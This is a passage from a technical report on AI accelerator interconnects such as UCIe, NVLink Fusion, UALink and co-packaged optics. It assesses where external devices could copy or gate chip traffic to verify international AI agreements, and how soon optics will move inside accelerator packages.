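Das Sharma lists input and output, memory and accelerators among the uses of UCIe, and compares its role in the package to that of PCIe on the circuit board. When an accelerator sits in a PCIe slot, the server's owner can place a device between it and the processor. When the accelerator is a chiplet, it sits a few millimetres from the processor and exchanges the same PCIe messages over UCIe. The message format is still public, but once the package is sealed, neither the owner nor an inspector can put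 a device on the link.

Publication matters earlier, while someone is still designing the package. Only the company behind both dies can build a part that fits a private link, whereas an outside supplier can design a chiplet for a UCIe link. The package designer can then include that chiplet without redesigning the compute die, provided the die has a suitable link to spare. So UCIe takes access away from people who handle finished hardware and gives some to the package designer's suppliers, who might one day supply a guarantee chiplet. This is an inference from how the standard works, since the consortium's documents don't discuss governance. Anyone can read the 3.0 specification, but only consortium members get the right to implement it with patent protection.

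UCIe traffic can also leave the package. Das Sharma sketches processors and memory drawers connected by fibre across racks, with a UCIe retimer and co-packaged optics in each package and CXL as the protocol. Such a link would run outside the package and use a public protocol, so UCIe doesn't always favour an internal security processor over an external one.

### NVLink Fusion

NVLink used to be available mainly to buyers of NVIDIA's own GPUs. NVLink Fusion extends it to custom accelerators and to other companies' CPUs. NVIDIA says Amazon Web Services (AWS) is adopting NVLink Fusion for its Trainium4 accelerator, and has since announced that the chip start-up d-Matrix will use it for its Raptor accelerators.

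The main part of the programme is a chiplet, and NVIDIA's slide deck *Building Custom AI Infrastructure with NVLink Fusion* shows how it fits into a custom accelerator. Suppose such an accelerator has to write a block of results into the memory of another accelerator in the rack.

1. A processing unit on the compute die issues the write, or hands it to a DMA engine. The request crosses the die's internal network to the edge.
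2. Circuits at the edge turn the request into a message similar to those of CHI, a protocol from the chip designer Arm for passing memory requests between parts of a chip. They pack it into the format of a UCIe link.
3. The message crosses the UCIe link to NVIDIA's chiplet, inside the accelerator's package.
4. In the chiplet, a converter translates the message into NVLink's own format and passes it to one of several NVLink ports.
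5. A SerDes sends it out of the package as an electrical signal, over the board and the rack's copper network, to an NVLink switch.
6. The switch forwards it to the destination, where a second NVLink chiplet reverses the steps.

In the version that NVIDIA illustrates, each accelerator has 18 NVLink connections, one to each of the rack's 18 switch chips. Each connection carries 100 GB/s of the accelerator's 1.8 TB/s. A device on a single connection would therefore handle a small share of the accelerator's traffic, as with the striped fibres of an optical link. The switches can also add up results from many accelerators and send out only the total, so the data that arrives at one accelerator may not match anything another one sent.

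The customer designs the compute die, often with help from a design partner such as Marvell, MediaTek or Alchip. NVIDIA supplies the chiplet, the switches and the network management software, and other suppliers build the rack to NVIDIA's architecture. NVIDIA says the NVLink specifics stay "contained within the chiplet", so the customer doesn't have to build NVLink, and the compute die needs only the interface to the chiplet.

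That interface uses UCIe at the lower layers and NVIDIA's own protocol at the top. A company building a device for the link between compute die and chiplet would need NVIDIA's version of the CHI-like protocol as well as the public UCIe standard. It would also need the agreement of the customer, who now decides what goes in the package. Until now, NVIDIA had to design in any device that sat in the path of NVLink traffic inside the package. Customers such as AWS or d-Matrix could now at least consider placing another chiplet between their compute die and NVIDIA's chiplet. The added chiplet would have to receive and resend everything at 3 TB/s, the rate that NVIDIA gives for each custom accelerator on the current generation of NVLink. NVIDIA's technical description of the programme doesn't set out licence terms, so it is unclear whether the contract allows such a chiplet.

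The compute die also remains partly independent of NVIDIA. NVIDIA says UCIe lets customers keep other options open for current or future chips. A die with a UCIe port could connect to NVIDIA's chiplet in one product and another company's in the next, if its designers allow for both protocols.

On the network side of the chiplet, little changes for an outsider, because the signal is ordinary NVLink. A custom accelerator that joins the programme can even leave an outsider worse off, if its previous scale-up link used an open protocol. The optical companies Ayar Labs and Lightmatter are also partners, and their engines would presumably attach on this side, replacing copper with fibre and leaving the chiplet's UCIe link unchanged.

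Customers can combine NVLink Fusion with any network card or scale-out switch, and AWS plans to keep its own cards. An interlock in the network card would work in such a rack as it does today. d-Matrix, however, plans to buy its network cards from NVIDIA.

### NVLink-C2C

NVLink-C2C links the CPU and the accelerator, and its traffic doesn't pass through an NVLink switch. NVIDIA describes its bandwidth as equal to more than 100 lanes of sixth-generation PCIe. Rubin's CPU link runs at 1.8 TB/s, which equals about 112 lanes at 16 GB/s each. The CPU and the accelerator can use the link to read and write each other's memory directly.

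NVIDIA supplies the scale-up link as a finished chiplet, but it licenses NVLink-C2C as a circuit design that customers build into their own CPUs or accelerators. Fujitsu's MONAKA-X, planned for the Japanese supercomputer FugakuNEXT, is one of the CPUs that could connect to NVIDIA's GPUs through NVLink Fusion.

A third party gains nothing from this licence, because the link's position and protocol stay the same. But NVIDIA lists PCIe as an alternative for connecting custom accelerators to the CPU, and the customer's choice matters to an inspector. A device could sit on a PCIe link if the board has room, whereas NVLink-C2C provides a path into the accelerator's memory that only NVIDIA and its licensees can build for.

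### UALink

UALink (Ultra Accelerator Link) does the same job as NVLink but belongs to a consortium whose board includes AMD, AWS, Google, Intel, Meta and Microsoft. The consortium published version 1.0 in April 2025.

Kalyanasundharam (2025), who works for AMD and co-chairs the consortium's technical task force, explains UALink's four layers in *Introducing UALink 200G 1.0 Specification*. As with NVLink, the traffic consists of requests to read, write or update another accelerator's memory. The protocol layer issues these requests, and the transaction layer packs them into 64-byte units called flits. The data link layer packs those into 640-byte flits, adds an error-detecting code and resends any that are damaged. The physical layer, a slightly modified form of Ethernet, adds error-correction data, which brings each one to 680 bytes. It sends them at 212.5 Gb/s per lane, which leaves the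 advertised 200 Gb/s for the original 640-byte flits.

A UALink "station" has four lanes and carries 800 Gb/s in each direction. An accelerator would need 15 stations to match the 1.5 TB/s that a Rubin GPU can send over NVLink. A single layer of switches can connect up to 1,024 accelerators, and each port of an accelerator leads to a different switch. *Analyzing Reverse Address Translation Overheads in Multi-GPU Scale-Up Pods* (2026) gives the example of 32 accelerators and 32 switches, with one lane between each accelerator and each switch, which makes 1,024 links. Accelerators spread their traffic evenly over their ports, so a tap on one of those links would record about one thirty-second of one accelerator's traffic.

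UALink's links run outside the package, over copper cables up to 4 metres long, within one to four racks. They use the same kinds of cables, connectors and retimers as Ethernet, which several companies make. A retimer with an extra output for copying the traffic is a more ordinary product for UALink than for NVLink, whose design makes one awkward to build. Its maker could get the physical parts from the Ethernet industry and the rules for interpreting the data from a public specification. No accelerator maker would have to cooperate, at least as long as the traffic isn't encrypted.

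An Ethernet receiver alone isn't enough to read the copy, though. UALink shortens memory addresses by referring back to earlier ones, so a tap would have to follow the link from the start to know where each piece of data is going. A flit can also mix requests and responses for several accelerators.

Gating is harder because the link treats missing data as an error, so a device that simply discarded a flit would probably trigger a request to resend it. The device would need a complete UALink connection on each side, so that it could accept everything from the sender, unpack it, and forward only what it allows. This would make it a small two-port switch, and it would add delay. The UALink Consortium's *UALink 200G 1.0 Specification Overview* (2025) sets a target of under 1,000 ns from a request to its response. If every accelerator had such a device on its links, the request and the response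 would each pass through two of them. At 60 ns per pass, the delay of a current retimer, the devices would add 240 ns, almost a quarter of the target, before inspecting anything.

A company that wanted to gate UALink traffic might do better to build the actual switch, which the open standard also permits.

UALink's openness has legal limits. Anyone can download UALink Consortium's *UALink 1.0 Specification* (2025), but the licence covers only internal evaluation. Non-members get no right to implement the standard and would do so at their own risk, so a maker of guarantee devices would probably have to join the consortium. That is still easier than meeting NVLink's condition, because joining a consortium is routine for a hardware company and doesn't depend on one competitor's consent.

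### The new specifications and the state of products

The latest UALink release, from April 2026, consists of four documents. StorageNewsletter's *Ultra Accelerator Link Consortium Publishes Four Specifications* reproduces the announcement. A common specification, now at version 2.0, lets switches do arithmetic on the data passing through them. A separate document covers the data link and physical layers, so that the consortium can raise the speed without changing the rest. A third standardises how switches and accelerators are managed.

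The fourth is the first UALink chiplet specification, which complies with UCIe 3.0. In 2025, the UALink Consortium had shown a tentative drawing of such a chiplet, with UCIe towards the compute die and eight lanes towards the outside, or 1.6 Tb/s in each direction. The arrangement closely resembles NVLink Fusion, with a custom compute die, a UCIe link and a chiplet that connects to the scale-up network. But any member could make the UALink chiplet, and the links on both sides would follow published standards. A company could build monitoring circuits into the chiplet and sell it, if an accelerator maker were willing to buy it.

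Products are further behind. In Converge Digest's *Kurtis Bowman, Chairman, UALink Consortium*, an interview from after the April release, Bowman says chips based on version 1.0 are in development and expects accelerators, switches and licensed designs to be fully available around 2027. He also works for AMD, so he has an interest in sounding optimistic. AMD's Helios racks run the UALink protocol over Ethernet switches, according to SemiAnalysis' *UALink*.

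### What the encryption hides

UALink also has optional encryption, called UALinkSec. Kalyanasundharam writes that it protects against a physical adversary who "may have placed a device (e.g., an interposer)" to read or alter the traffic. (Here "interposer" means a device inserted into the link, not a silicon interposer.) An inspector's tap is also such a device, and UALinkSec cannot distinguish it from an attacker's.

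UALinkSec encrypts requests, the data sent with them and the responses all the way from one accelerator to the other, and the switch in between forwards them without decrypting them. A tap on the link therefore could not read the model's weights or the results of calculations. The identifiers of the sending and receiving accelerators have to stay visible because switches use them to route each message, so a device on the link can presumably read them too. It can also measure how much data flows and when. From this it could tell which accelerators are working together and roughly how hard, but not what they are computing.

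A gate without keys could still use that information. It could block all traffic between two groups of accelerators that an agreement forbids from working together, but it couldn't allow one kind of calculation and refuse another. It also couldn't reliably alter messages unnoticed if the operator turns on authentication, which reveals changes to the data. *Securing UALink* (Neustadter and van der Leest, 2026) explains that authentication is optional in UALinkSec, while encryption is mandatory once UALinkSec is in use. Neustadter and van der Leest work for Synopsys. Both Synopsys and Cadence offer chip designers a ready-made UALinkSec circuit, so operators who want encryption should have little trouble getting it.

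One remedy is to give the guarantee device the keys. On a platform with confidential computing, the customer who rents the accelerators controls UALinkSec, not the data centre's owner, so an inspector would need that customer's cooperation or an agreement that made it a condition of using the hardware. Petrie and colleagues avoid this problem by having the guarantee processor do the encrypting itself, but the processor must then sit between the accelerator and any other encryption.

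A device that only reads traffic could work with a copy of the keys, but one that changes messages needs more care. UALinkSec uses AES-GCM, a common encryption method that combines each message with a number used only once. Petrie and Aarne point out that reusing that number even once can let an attacker work out the secret key. A device would create this risk if it decrypted a message, changed it and encrypted it again with the same key and number. A safer design would split the connection in two, with separate keys on each side, but both accelerators would then have to accept the device as their partner. One UALink station runs at 800 Gb/s. Petrie and Aarne note that modern network cards offer up to that speed and commonly have built-in encryption, so the speed is within reach for one station. An accelerator as well connected as Rubin would need the equivalent of 15 such cards.

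In-network arithmetic on UALink's new switches is hard to reconcile with end-to-end encryption, because a switch can't add up numbers it can't read, at least with ordinary encryption. Operators presumably have to either give the switch keys or leave some traffic unencrypted. If they do either for speed, more of the traffic may be readable outside the accelerators than end-to-end encryption would suggest.

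NVLink has also gained encryption. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) found that earlier releases of NVIDIA's confidential computing left NVLink traffic unencrypted for the sake of performance, and that an attacker on the links or at the switches might have been able to read or change it. With Blackwell, the encryption covers NVLink as well as PCIe transfers and the commands sent to the GPU (*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, 2026). The performance overhead grows with the amount of traffic between GPUs, so operators have some reason to leave encryption off for jobs that don't need it.

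In a custom accelerator with NVIDIA's chiplet, either the chiplet or the compute die could encrypt the data, and NVIDIA's slides don't show which does. If the chiplet does, the data leaves the compute die over the UCIe link unencrypted, and the best place to observe it is inside the package. If the compute die does, even a chiplet placed between the two would receive only encrypted data. The same question arises for a UALink chiplet.

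### Ethernet as the scale-up network

Some companies would rather use Ethernet for scale-up links than a new protocol. APNIC's *Scale-up fabrics* (2025) reports that Broadcom has published its own specification, Scale-Up Ethernet, and aims to standardise it through the Open Compute Project, an industry body for data-centre hardware. The project calls its work on the subject ESUN (Ethernet for Scale-Up Networking). Of all the options, Ethernet should suit an outside device best, because many companies already make Ethernet switches, test equipment and retimers, and a monitoring device could reuse much of their technology. But the device may be unable to read the contents of standard frames, since an accelerator maker can carry its own memory commands inside them, and encryption would hide the contents as it does on UALink. Bowman argues in Converge Digest that Ethernet needs three to four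 times as much silicon as UALink and so more power, but he chairs the competing UALink consortium. If his figures are roughly right, a gate built from Ethernet parts would have a similar penalty in silicon and power.

### Reach, copy and gate

The table applies the test from the HBM example to each link. Its last three columns are inferences from the published designs. "Outsider" means a party that works on finished hardware without the accelerator maker's help.

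| Link | Protocol | Can an outsider reach it? | Can an outsider copy it? | Can an outsider gate it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCIe between chiplets | Public lower layers; the top layer may be private | No. The package designer can add a chiplet before assembly | No. The maker could export small samples | No |
| NVLink Fusion, compute die to NVLink chiplet | UCIe below, NVIDIA's own on top | No. The customer designs this package, so it could add a chiplet if NVIDIA's terms allow | No | No |
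| NVLink Fusion, NVLink chiplet to switch | NVIDIA's own | Yes, at connectors and in the switch tray | Doubtful without NVIDIA; encryption may hide the contents | Very doubtful |
| NVLink-C2C | NVIDIA's own, licensed for custom chips | Only by redesigning the board | Very doubtful | Very doubtful |
| UALink between packages | Public to read; consortium members may implement it | Yes | Yes, with a purpose-built receiver; UALinkSec hides the contents | Yes in principle, with a device like a small switch; without keys, only by sender, receiver and volume |
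| Ethernet scale-up (ESUN) | Public frames; the contents may be private | Yes | Yes, with adapted Ethernet equipment; encryption may hide the contents | Yes in principle, with the same limits if the traffic is encrypted |

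## How soon will the accelerator's links move inside the package?

An outsider can physically reach a scale-up link today, whichever protocol it carries, because the link leaves the accelerator's package on copper. Putting CPO in that package would end that access. But most of the CPO that companies now sell or plan goes into switches, which leaves the accelerator's copper in place. The table lists the three events separately, as they stood in November 2026.

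| Event | Status | Likely date | Effect on the accelerator's own links |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPO in scale-out switches | On sale; one cloud company uses them to connect more than 10,000 GPUs | 2025 to 2026 | None |
| CPO in scale-up switches | NVIDIA plans them for systems of several racks | Small numbers in 2027, volume in 2028 or later | None; fibre carries the traffic between racks |
| CPO in accelerator packages | Prototypes; analysts disagree about NVIDIA's plans | Mid-to-late 2028 at the earliest, possibly years later | Fibre replaces the copper of the scale-up link |

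### Scale-out switches

NVIDIA unveiled its first CPO switches in 2025. On 16 November 2026, Lambda, which rents out AI hardware, announced that it had used them to connect more than 10,000 Blackwell Ultra GPUs at its campus in Quebec. Photonics Online's *Lambda Announces World's First Large-Scale CPO Deployment Of NVIDIA Photonics Switches* reproduces the press release.

Rojas (2026), in *Lambda connects 10,000 Blackwell Ultra GPUs with NVIDIA photonics switches*, explains that the photonics switches connect GB300 NVL72 racks to one another. The 72 GPUs in each rack still exchange data over copper NVLink, and an interlock in the network card would still work.

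Lambda found that the new switches had 3.8% lower latency than conventional optics at rack scale and 10.1% lower latency at pod scale (a group of racks). Their optics also ran cooler, at a median of 36°C instead of 51°C. NVIDIA claims up to 15 times higher reliability. Lambda, as a buyer, and NVIDIA, as the seller, both want the product to look good, but their figures suggest that CPO in scale-out switches is past the experimental stage.

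NVIDIA is extending CPO to the Rubin generation's Ethernet switch, which carries 102.4 Tb/s. Counterpoint Research's *From Blackwell to Feynman* (2026) forecasts a pluggable module without its own signal processor at the network card's end of the cable. The accelerator's side of the scale-out network would therefore keep a removable part.

### Scale-up switches

NVIDIA names its large systems after the number of GPUs in the scale-up domain. Today's NVL72 fills one rack, of a design called Oberon. According to NVIDIA's technical blog, the next generation, Rubin Ultra, will also come as NVL576, which joins eight 72-GPU racks "with copper and direct optical connections". *Nvidia* (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2026), a report by the research firm SemiAnalysis on the company's March 2026 conference, describes CPO on the switches for the traffic between racks. The links inside each rack stay on copper,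 as in NVIDIA's 576-GPU prototype.

Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia updates data center roadmap with Rosa CPU and stacked Feynman GPUs* (2026) puts Rubin Ultra in 2027. Patel and colleagues expected few NVL576 systems even then, mainly for testing. By July 2026, SemiAnalysis was more pessimistic. 龙's *SemiAnalysis再度盘前爆料* reports that the firm expected problems with CPO to delay NVL576 or limit it to small batches, and that it did not expect NVLink switches with CPO to be ready until the generation after Rubin Ultra.

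SemiAnalysis also reported trouble with copper. NVIDIA's next rack design, Kyber, holds 144 GPUs and replaces the cables between compute trays and switch trays with a large circuit board called a midplane. The midplane has 78 layers and is very hard to make, so SemiAnalysis expected Kyber to be delayed by more than a year, to 2028. James (2026) adds in *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* that NVIDIA dropped a stopgap design after customers objected. 龙 describes the stopgap as two Oberon racks back to back, joined entirely by copper.

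NVIDIA disputes the delay and says its product roadmap has not changed, according to TechNews' *SemiAnalysis 再爆 Kyber 延後，輝達否認* (2026). In November, interim chief executive Colette Kress again said the roadmap was on track, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). Her statement is too general to settle whether NVL576 will ship in quantity. The laser makers Lumentum and Coherent offer some independent evidence. TecnoAndroid's *NVIDIA Optics on Interposer* reports that they expect revenue from scale-out CPO to begin in the second half of 2026 and scale-up volumes to follow. They also have an interest in sounding optimistic, but they expect the same order of events as SemiAnalysis.

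### The disagreement over Feynman

Feynman, the generation after Rubin Ultra, is due in 2028. Its largest system, NVL1152, joins eight Kyber racks. Public statements conflict about how the GPUs will connect to the switches inside each rack, which determines whether Feynman will have optics in the GPU's package.

NVIDIA's blog says NVL1152 will use optical links "for rack-to-rack scale-up", but doesn't specify the links inside a rack. In his March 2026 keynote, Jensen Huang, then chief executive, promised copper and CPO versions of Kyber. A day later, according to Patel and colleagues, he told financial analysts that NVL1152 would be "all CPO". Taken literally, this means the link from each GPU to its first switch would also be optical, with an optical engine in the GPU's package.

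Counterpoint writes that NVIDIA is designing Feynman GPUs with silicon photonics on the GPU package, almost certainly with external lasers at first. It expects NVIDIA to attach the optics through the OCI standard and keep its own NVLink protocol.

Patel and colleagues disagree. Their best estimate is copper within each rack and CPO on the switches between racks, as in NVL576. They argue that NVIDIA tends to use optics only where it can't use copper. They accept that copper is near its limit, because NVIDIA has not managed to double the speed of its electrical lanes again, and a short die-to-die link to an optical engine would ease the problem. But they think manufacturing difficulty, cost and reliability still favour copper between GPU and switch for Feynman, and they warn that plans this far ahead could easily change.

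The disagreement depends on whether NVIDIA needs the bandwidth enough to accept the manufacturing risk. Chen (2026) reports in *Nvidia CPO roadmap positions TSMC COUPE for next AI infrastructure wave* that bandwidth per rack is to rise from about 130 TB/s in Blackwell to more than 1,000 TB/s in Feynman. If the Feynman figure describes a Kyber rack with 144 GPUs, each GPU would have about 7 TB/s, slightly less than twice the 3.6 TB/s that NVIDIA gave for Rubin at launch. NVIDIA would then need faster lanes, roughly twice as many lanes, or optics at the GPU.

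Later evidence slightly favours SemiAnalysis. NVIDIA's roadmap labels switch products as CPO. 大原 (2026), in *「銅配線はまだ重要か？ 答えはYesだ」 NVIDIA CEOジェンスンが語った2028年ロードマップとNVLink 8の衝撃*, reports that the slide for 2028 shows a CPO version of NVLink 8 but lists only stacked dies and custom memory as features of the Feynman GPU itself. The reported problems with NVL576 make a bigger step a year later less likely. If Kyber does not arrive until 2028, NVIDIA would also have to connect eight of the new racks, using new optics, in the rack's first year.

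The Optics-on-Interposer prototype is still in research and, as Liang reports, aimed at needs after 2028, so it doesn't bring the date forward. A less ambitious design, with the optical engine on the package substrate, could come sooner.

But if Kyber's copper midplane stays too hard to make, optical links inside the rack become more attractive, and NVIDIA might adopt them earlier than Patel and colleagues expect.

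Huang's resignation in November 2026 adds some uncertainty. UDN's *後黃仁勳時代 GPU平台推進出現雜音 輝達VR傳延後放量牽動台鏈* credits him with pushing suppliers towards new materials and CPO, and reports industry doubts that Feynman's specifications will survive without him. These doubts are industry talk and deserve caution. The same article claims that a memory shortage has delayed large Rubin shipments until the first half of 2027, but two days later NVIDIA reported nearly $20 billion of Rubin revenue from a single quarter.

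NVIDIA has said only that Feynman is due in 2028. Rubin's production shipments began in the second half of 2026, so mid-to-late 2028 is a reasonable guess for Feynman. If Counterpoint is right, Feynman will be the first GPU generation with optics in the package. SemiAnalysis expects that change in a later generation, which has no public date.

### Other accelerator makers

AMD is working on co-packaged optics with the chip manufacturer GlobalFoundries. DonanımHaber's *Nvidia’nın silikon fotonik teknolojisi planlanandan 5 yıl erken geliyor*, a secondary report, puts the arrival of AMD's version at about the same time as its MI500 accelerators, but doesn't specify whether the optics would go into the accelerator or a switch. SemiAnalysis treats a version of the MI500 as a competitor to Rubin Ultra, so AMD could conceivably be ahead of NVIDIA, but there is little evidence for this.

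UDN's *AI 下一戰轉向光互連* reports a September 2026 talk by Radha Nagarajan, a senior vice president at Marvell, which helps other companies design custom accelerators. He thinks near-packaged optics may reach the market in 2027 or 2028, before full CPO. He expects optical links to spread from the switch to the accelerator after that, and Marvell is exploring designs for both. If he is right about the order, some accelerators will go through a stage in which the optical engine is outside the package and perhaps removable. That would suit an external security processor better than CPO would.

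Broadcom's accelerator package with an optical engine was an experiment, and the larger one from Ayar Labs and Alchip is a proposal. Both make the design credible, but neither shows when accelerators' links will move inside the package. Custom accelerators that use NVLink Fusion, such as AWS's Trainium4, get their scale-up link from NVIDIA's chiplet. They would presumably switch to optics when NVIDIA or one of its optical partners offers a suitable part.

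Companies can use light for scale-up without waiting for CPO in the accelerator, as Google does. Counterpoint notes that Google's scale-up network already contains optical circuit switches, which use tiny mirrors to steer light from one fibre to another. Where such designs are good enough, buyers have less reason to demand optics in the accelerator's package.

### Reasons for a slower change

In October 2026, NVIDIA, the company furthest ahead with CPO, announced a new pluggable format with the network equipment maker Cisco, in an announcement carried by Investing News Network. The Ultra-Dense Small Form Factor Pluggable (USFP) is a removable module for electrical signals of 400 Gb/s per lane, twice the current speed. The first modules will have 16 lanes and carry 6.4 Tb/s in each direction, four times as much as today's module of about the same size. The companies plan versions with 32 lanes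 or more.

Cisco argues that USFP lets operators keep working in a way they already know. NVIDIA and Cisco intend to publish an open specification, and the format is meant for network cards as well as switches. If it succeeds, the accelerator's route to the scale-out network will still include a removable, standard module in the generation after today's 200 Gb/s lanes, and an outsider could keep using that position.

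USFP is weaker evidence about NVLink, because the announcement concerns Ethernet networks. But it does weaken one argument for moving links into the package soon. If a 400 Gb/s signal can travel from a switch chip to the front panel, copper may still be usable at that speed over short distances. NVLink inside a rack is harder because the path is longer and there are far more lanes per accelerator.

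Ease of repair is another reason to put optics in switches rather than GPU packages. NVIDIA says operators can replace a Rubin rack's NVLink switch trays while the rack keeps running, and that the rack continues to work with several trays missing. A failed optical engine in a switch tray would therefore be manageable. If the engine were soldered into the GPU's package, the same fault could mean replacing two compute dies and eight stacks of scarce memory, or running the GPU with fewer links. Lambda's good results with switches don't show whether buyers will accept this risk for GPUs.

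Supply may also hold optics back. Nagarajan says demand for indium phosphide, the material for high-speed lasers, is growing faster than suppliers can expand. He also points to a shortage of the large, high-quality package substrates that big switches and accelerators need. Putting optics on the substrate would require an even larger one.

### Comparing the clocks

For governance, the date when older accelerators stop being useful at the frontier matters more than the date when the first optical accelerator ships. Petrie and Aarne estimated a similar delay for guarantee processors that the manufacturer builds into the accelerator or its board. They estimate that adding the processors to all leading designs would take 1 to 4 years, and that the old generation would remain useful for frontier development for another 2.7 to 3.9 years after the new one launches. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years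 from the day the manufacturer starts work.

They call the design time a rough estimate, since NVIDIA doesn't publish its engineering schedules. Some of their sources give three years for a major change. They base the displacement time on data from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware. Epoch finds that the total computing power of NVIDIA's chips has grown by a factor of about 2.3 a year since 2019, so each generation soon becomes a small part of the total.

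If accelerators with packaged optics first ship between the middle and the end of 2028, and every leading maker switches at once, accelerators with copper scale-up links would still matter at the frontier until some time between early 2031 (2.7 years after the earlier date) and late 2032 (3.9 years after the later one). If manufacturers also begin work on an integrated guarantee processor in January 2027, a date chosen only for illustration, accelerators with the processor would have displaced those without it 3.7 to 7.9 years later, between late 2030 and late 2034.

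These two ranges overlap, but comparing their ends exaggerates the uncertainty, because both include the time needed to displace old chips. If old chips stay in use longer, both changes are delayed by about the same amount. The gap between the changes therefore depends on the launch dates. With 1 to 4 years of design work, the integrated processor would launch between January 2028 and January 2031, which could be anywhere from a year before the optical accelerators to two and a half years after them. With the three-year design time, it would launch in January 2030, at least a year after them. New accelerators sold in that interval would have no copper scale-up link for an external device and no guarantee processor inside, so an external device could use only their network and host links.

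The absolute dates depend heavily on how fast the stock of chips grows. In a simple model where everything installed after a launch belongs to the new generation, growth of 2.3 times a year shrinks the old generation's share to about 11% after 2.7 years and 4% after 3.9. The table shows when the old generation would fall to those same two shares at different growth rates.

| Yearly growth in installed computing power | Displacement time | Copper designs matter until | Integrated processor, begun January 2027, prevails |
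|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.0 to 3.0 years | Mid-2030 to end of 2031 | Early 2030 to end of 2033 |
| 2.3 times | 2.7 to 3.9 years | Early 2031 to late 2032 | Late 2030 to late 2034 |
| 1.5 times | 5.5 to 8.0 years | Early 2034 to early 2037 | Mid-2033 to early 2039 |

Recent data support the faster rate. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power, from all makers, tripled in 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* finds that Blackwell largely displaced the H100 and H200 in NVIDIA's sales that year, so the immediate switch assumed in the model is only somewhat too fast.

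Growth at this pace may not last. Petrie and Aarne warn that after 2030 it would require a significant share of the world's electricity. Older chips are also keeping their value. Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026) reports Kress's statement that customers renewing multiyear rentals of Hopper chips, the H100's generation, agreed to pay up to twice the original rate. These customers may be running models instead of training new ones, so the renewals don't contradict the estimate for frontier development. But the continued use of older chips means that an agreement covering all large-scale AI computing would have to deal with copper-linked accelerators for longer than the table suggests.

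The assumption that a whole generation switches to optics at once is the most likely to fail. Patel and colleagues expect NVIDIA to sell Feynman in all-copper racks of 72 and 144 GPUs alongside NVL1152, and Huang also promised a copper version in his keynote. Buyers of those racks would still be installing new accelerators with external copper links after 2028, which would push the end of the copper period past 2032 even at today's growth rate.

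Operators might be able to fit an external device for the copper scale-up link to racks they already own, so it would not have to wait for a new generation of accelerators to replace the old. Under the middle row of the table, a device ready in January 2029 would have roughly two to four years of use at the frontier. Petrie and Aarne wanted their hardware ready for large-scale use by 2027, because developers may still rely in the 2030s on data centres built between 2025 and 2030.

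## Which outside positions remain, and what would they still see?

An external device on the copper scale-up link may be useful at the frontier for only a few years. A scheme meant to last longer needs positions that will stay accessible once optics move into the package. From the package outward, these are the host link, the network card, the scale-up switch, the fibres between racks, and the point where cables leave the data centre. The entries below are partly inferences from how the hardware works.

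| Position | What passes | Copy? | Gate? | Whose help it takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host link (PCIe) | Data and, in many servers, the accelerator's programs | Yes, where the board has room | Yes | The server's maker or owner |
| Network card | Traffic with storage and other scale-up domains | Yes | Yes | A maker of network cards |
| Scale-up switch | Everything the accelerators in a domain send one another | Yes, inside the switch chip | Yes | The switch maker, which for NVLink means NVIDIA |
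| Fibres between racks | Mostly data that accelerators share during large jobs | Yes, if the splitter gets enough light | Only by cutting the link or adding a powered device | The operator, plus NVIDIA for the NVLink protocol |
| Data-centre edge | Prompts, answers, files and remote administration | Yes | Yes | The operator |

### Taps near the chip and taps further out

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) explains why taps are much harder to build near the chip. A chip-level tap would sit on an accelerator's connection to its memory or to other accelerators. Its builder would have to modify cutting-edge parts that move terabytes per second. They would also have to work with NVIDIA's proprietary protocol to tap the links between accelerators, or get inside the package that already contains the memory to tap the memory connection. A tap at the server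 level or above can use network cards, InfiniBand links or network switches, which carry around 100 GB/s, follow more open specifications, and are easier to replace.

Nobody can store all the traffic even there, since 100 GB/s fills a 1 TB drive in ten seconds. The taps have to sample it at random or process it as it passes.

The outer taps also miss a lot. Baker and colleagues suggest that they may work better as a supplement to partial re-execution, in which trusted chips rerun random pieces of a declared job and compare the results, than as a guarantee on their own. A tap on every accelerator would record more, including the kernels (the small programs that a GPU runs), and the verifier could rerun some kernels to confirm that they do what the developer claims. But the verifier would also have to show that all the recorded kernels and data came only from the declared code, which Baker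 and colleagues call an unsolved problem.

### The host link and the network card

The host link is slower than NVLink, but in a server where the CPU controls the accelerator over PCIe, it carries the kernels that the accelerator runs. A security processor placed in line on that link could record each kernel and block unapproved ones. In Rubin, the CPU presumably sends its commands over NVLink-C2C, so a security processor on PCIe would mainly see traffic between the accelerator and the network card.

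Petrie and Aarne say a third party could also replace the server's management controller, a small computer that monitors and manages the machine. It sits beside the main data path, so it could probably measure activity and shut the server down, but it couldn't inspect the data. They also warn that an attacker can disconnect a retrofitted part more easily than a built-in one, so the enclosure has to protect the connection as well as the two devices.

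The network card sees whatever leaves the scale-up domain. During training, this traffic includes gradients, the corrections to a model's weights that groups of accelerators calculate separately and then combine. When a model is answering users, the traffic can include the KV cache, a record of the conversation so far that one group of accelerators passes to another. Weights and datasets also arrive from storage through the network card, at least where compute and storage traffic use the same cards.

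Whether a copy is readable depends on the accelerator. Cankaya reported in April 2026 that NVIDIA was moving towards encryption everywhere, while Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium and AMD's Instinct accelerators didn't encrypt their interconnects. If the server's software holds the keys, the operator can save them for a secure facility to decrypt the recordings later. NVIDIA's confidential computing hides the keys even from the operator. Baker and colleagues suggest either switching it off in normal operation or, if the hardware allows, releasing the keys only to chips that the operator supervises.

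One form of gating doesn't require reading the traffic. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, propose capping the bandwidth in and out of a group of accelerators. In their example, 128 chips have fast links to one another and an outside link that can carry a chatbot's text but is too slow for gradients.

Serving text to users takes far less bandwidth than training. Cankaya estimates that his standard unit, 32 servers with 256 H100 or H200 accelerators, produces about 0.77 Gb/s of text for users when fully busy, so a cap of 10 Gb/s would not affect it. But the gradients of a model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, come to 2 TB. Sending them would take about 27 minutes at 10 Gb/s, compared with a sixth of a second over 256 network links of 400 Gb/s. Training normally needs such an exchange at every step, so the cap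 would make it extremely slow.

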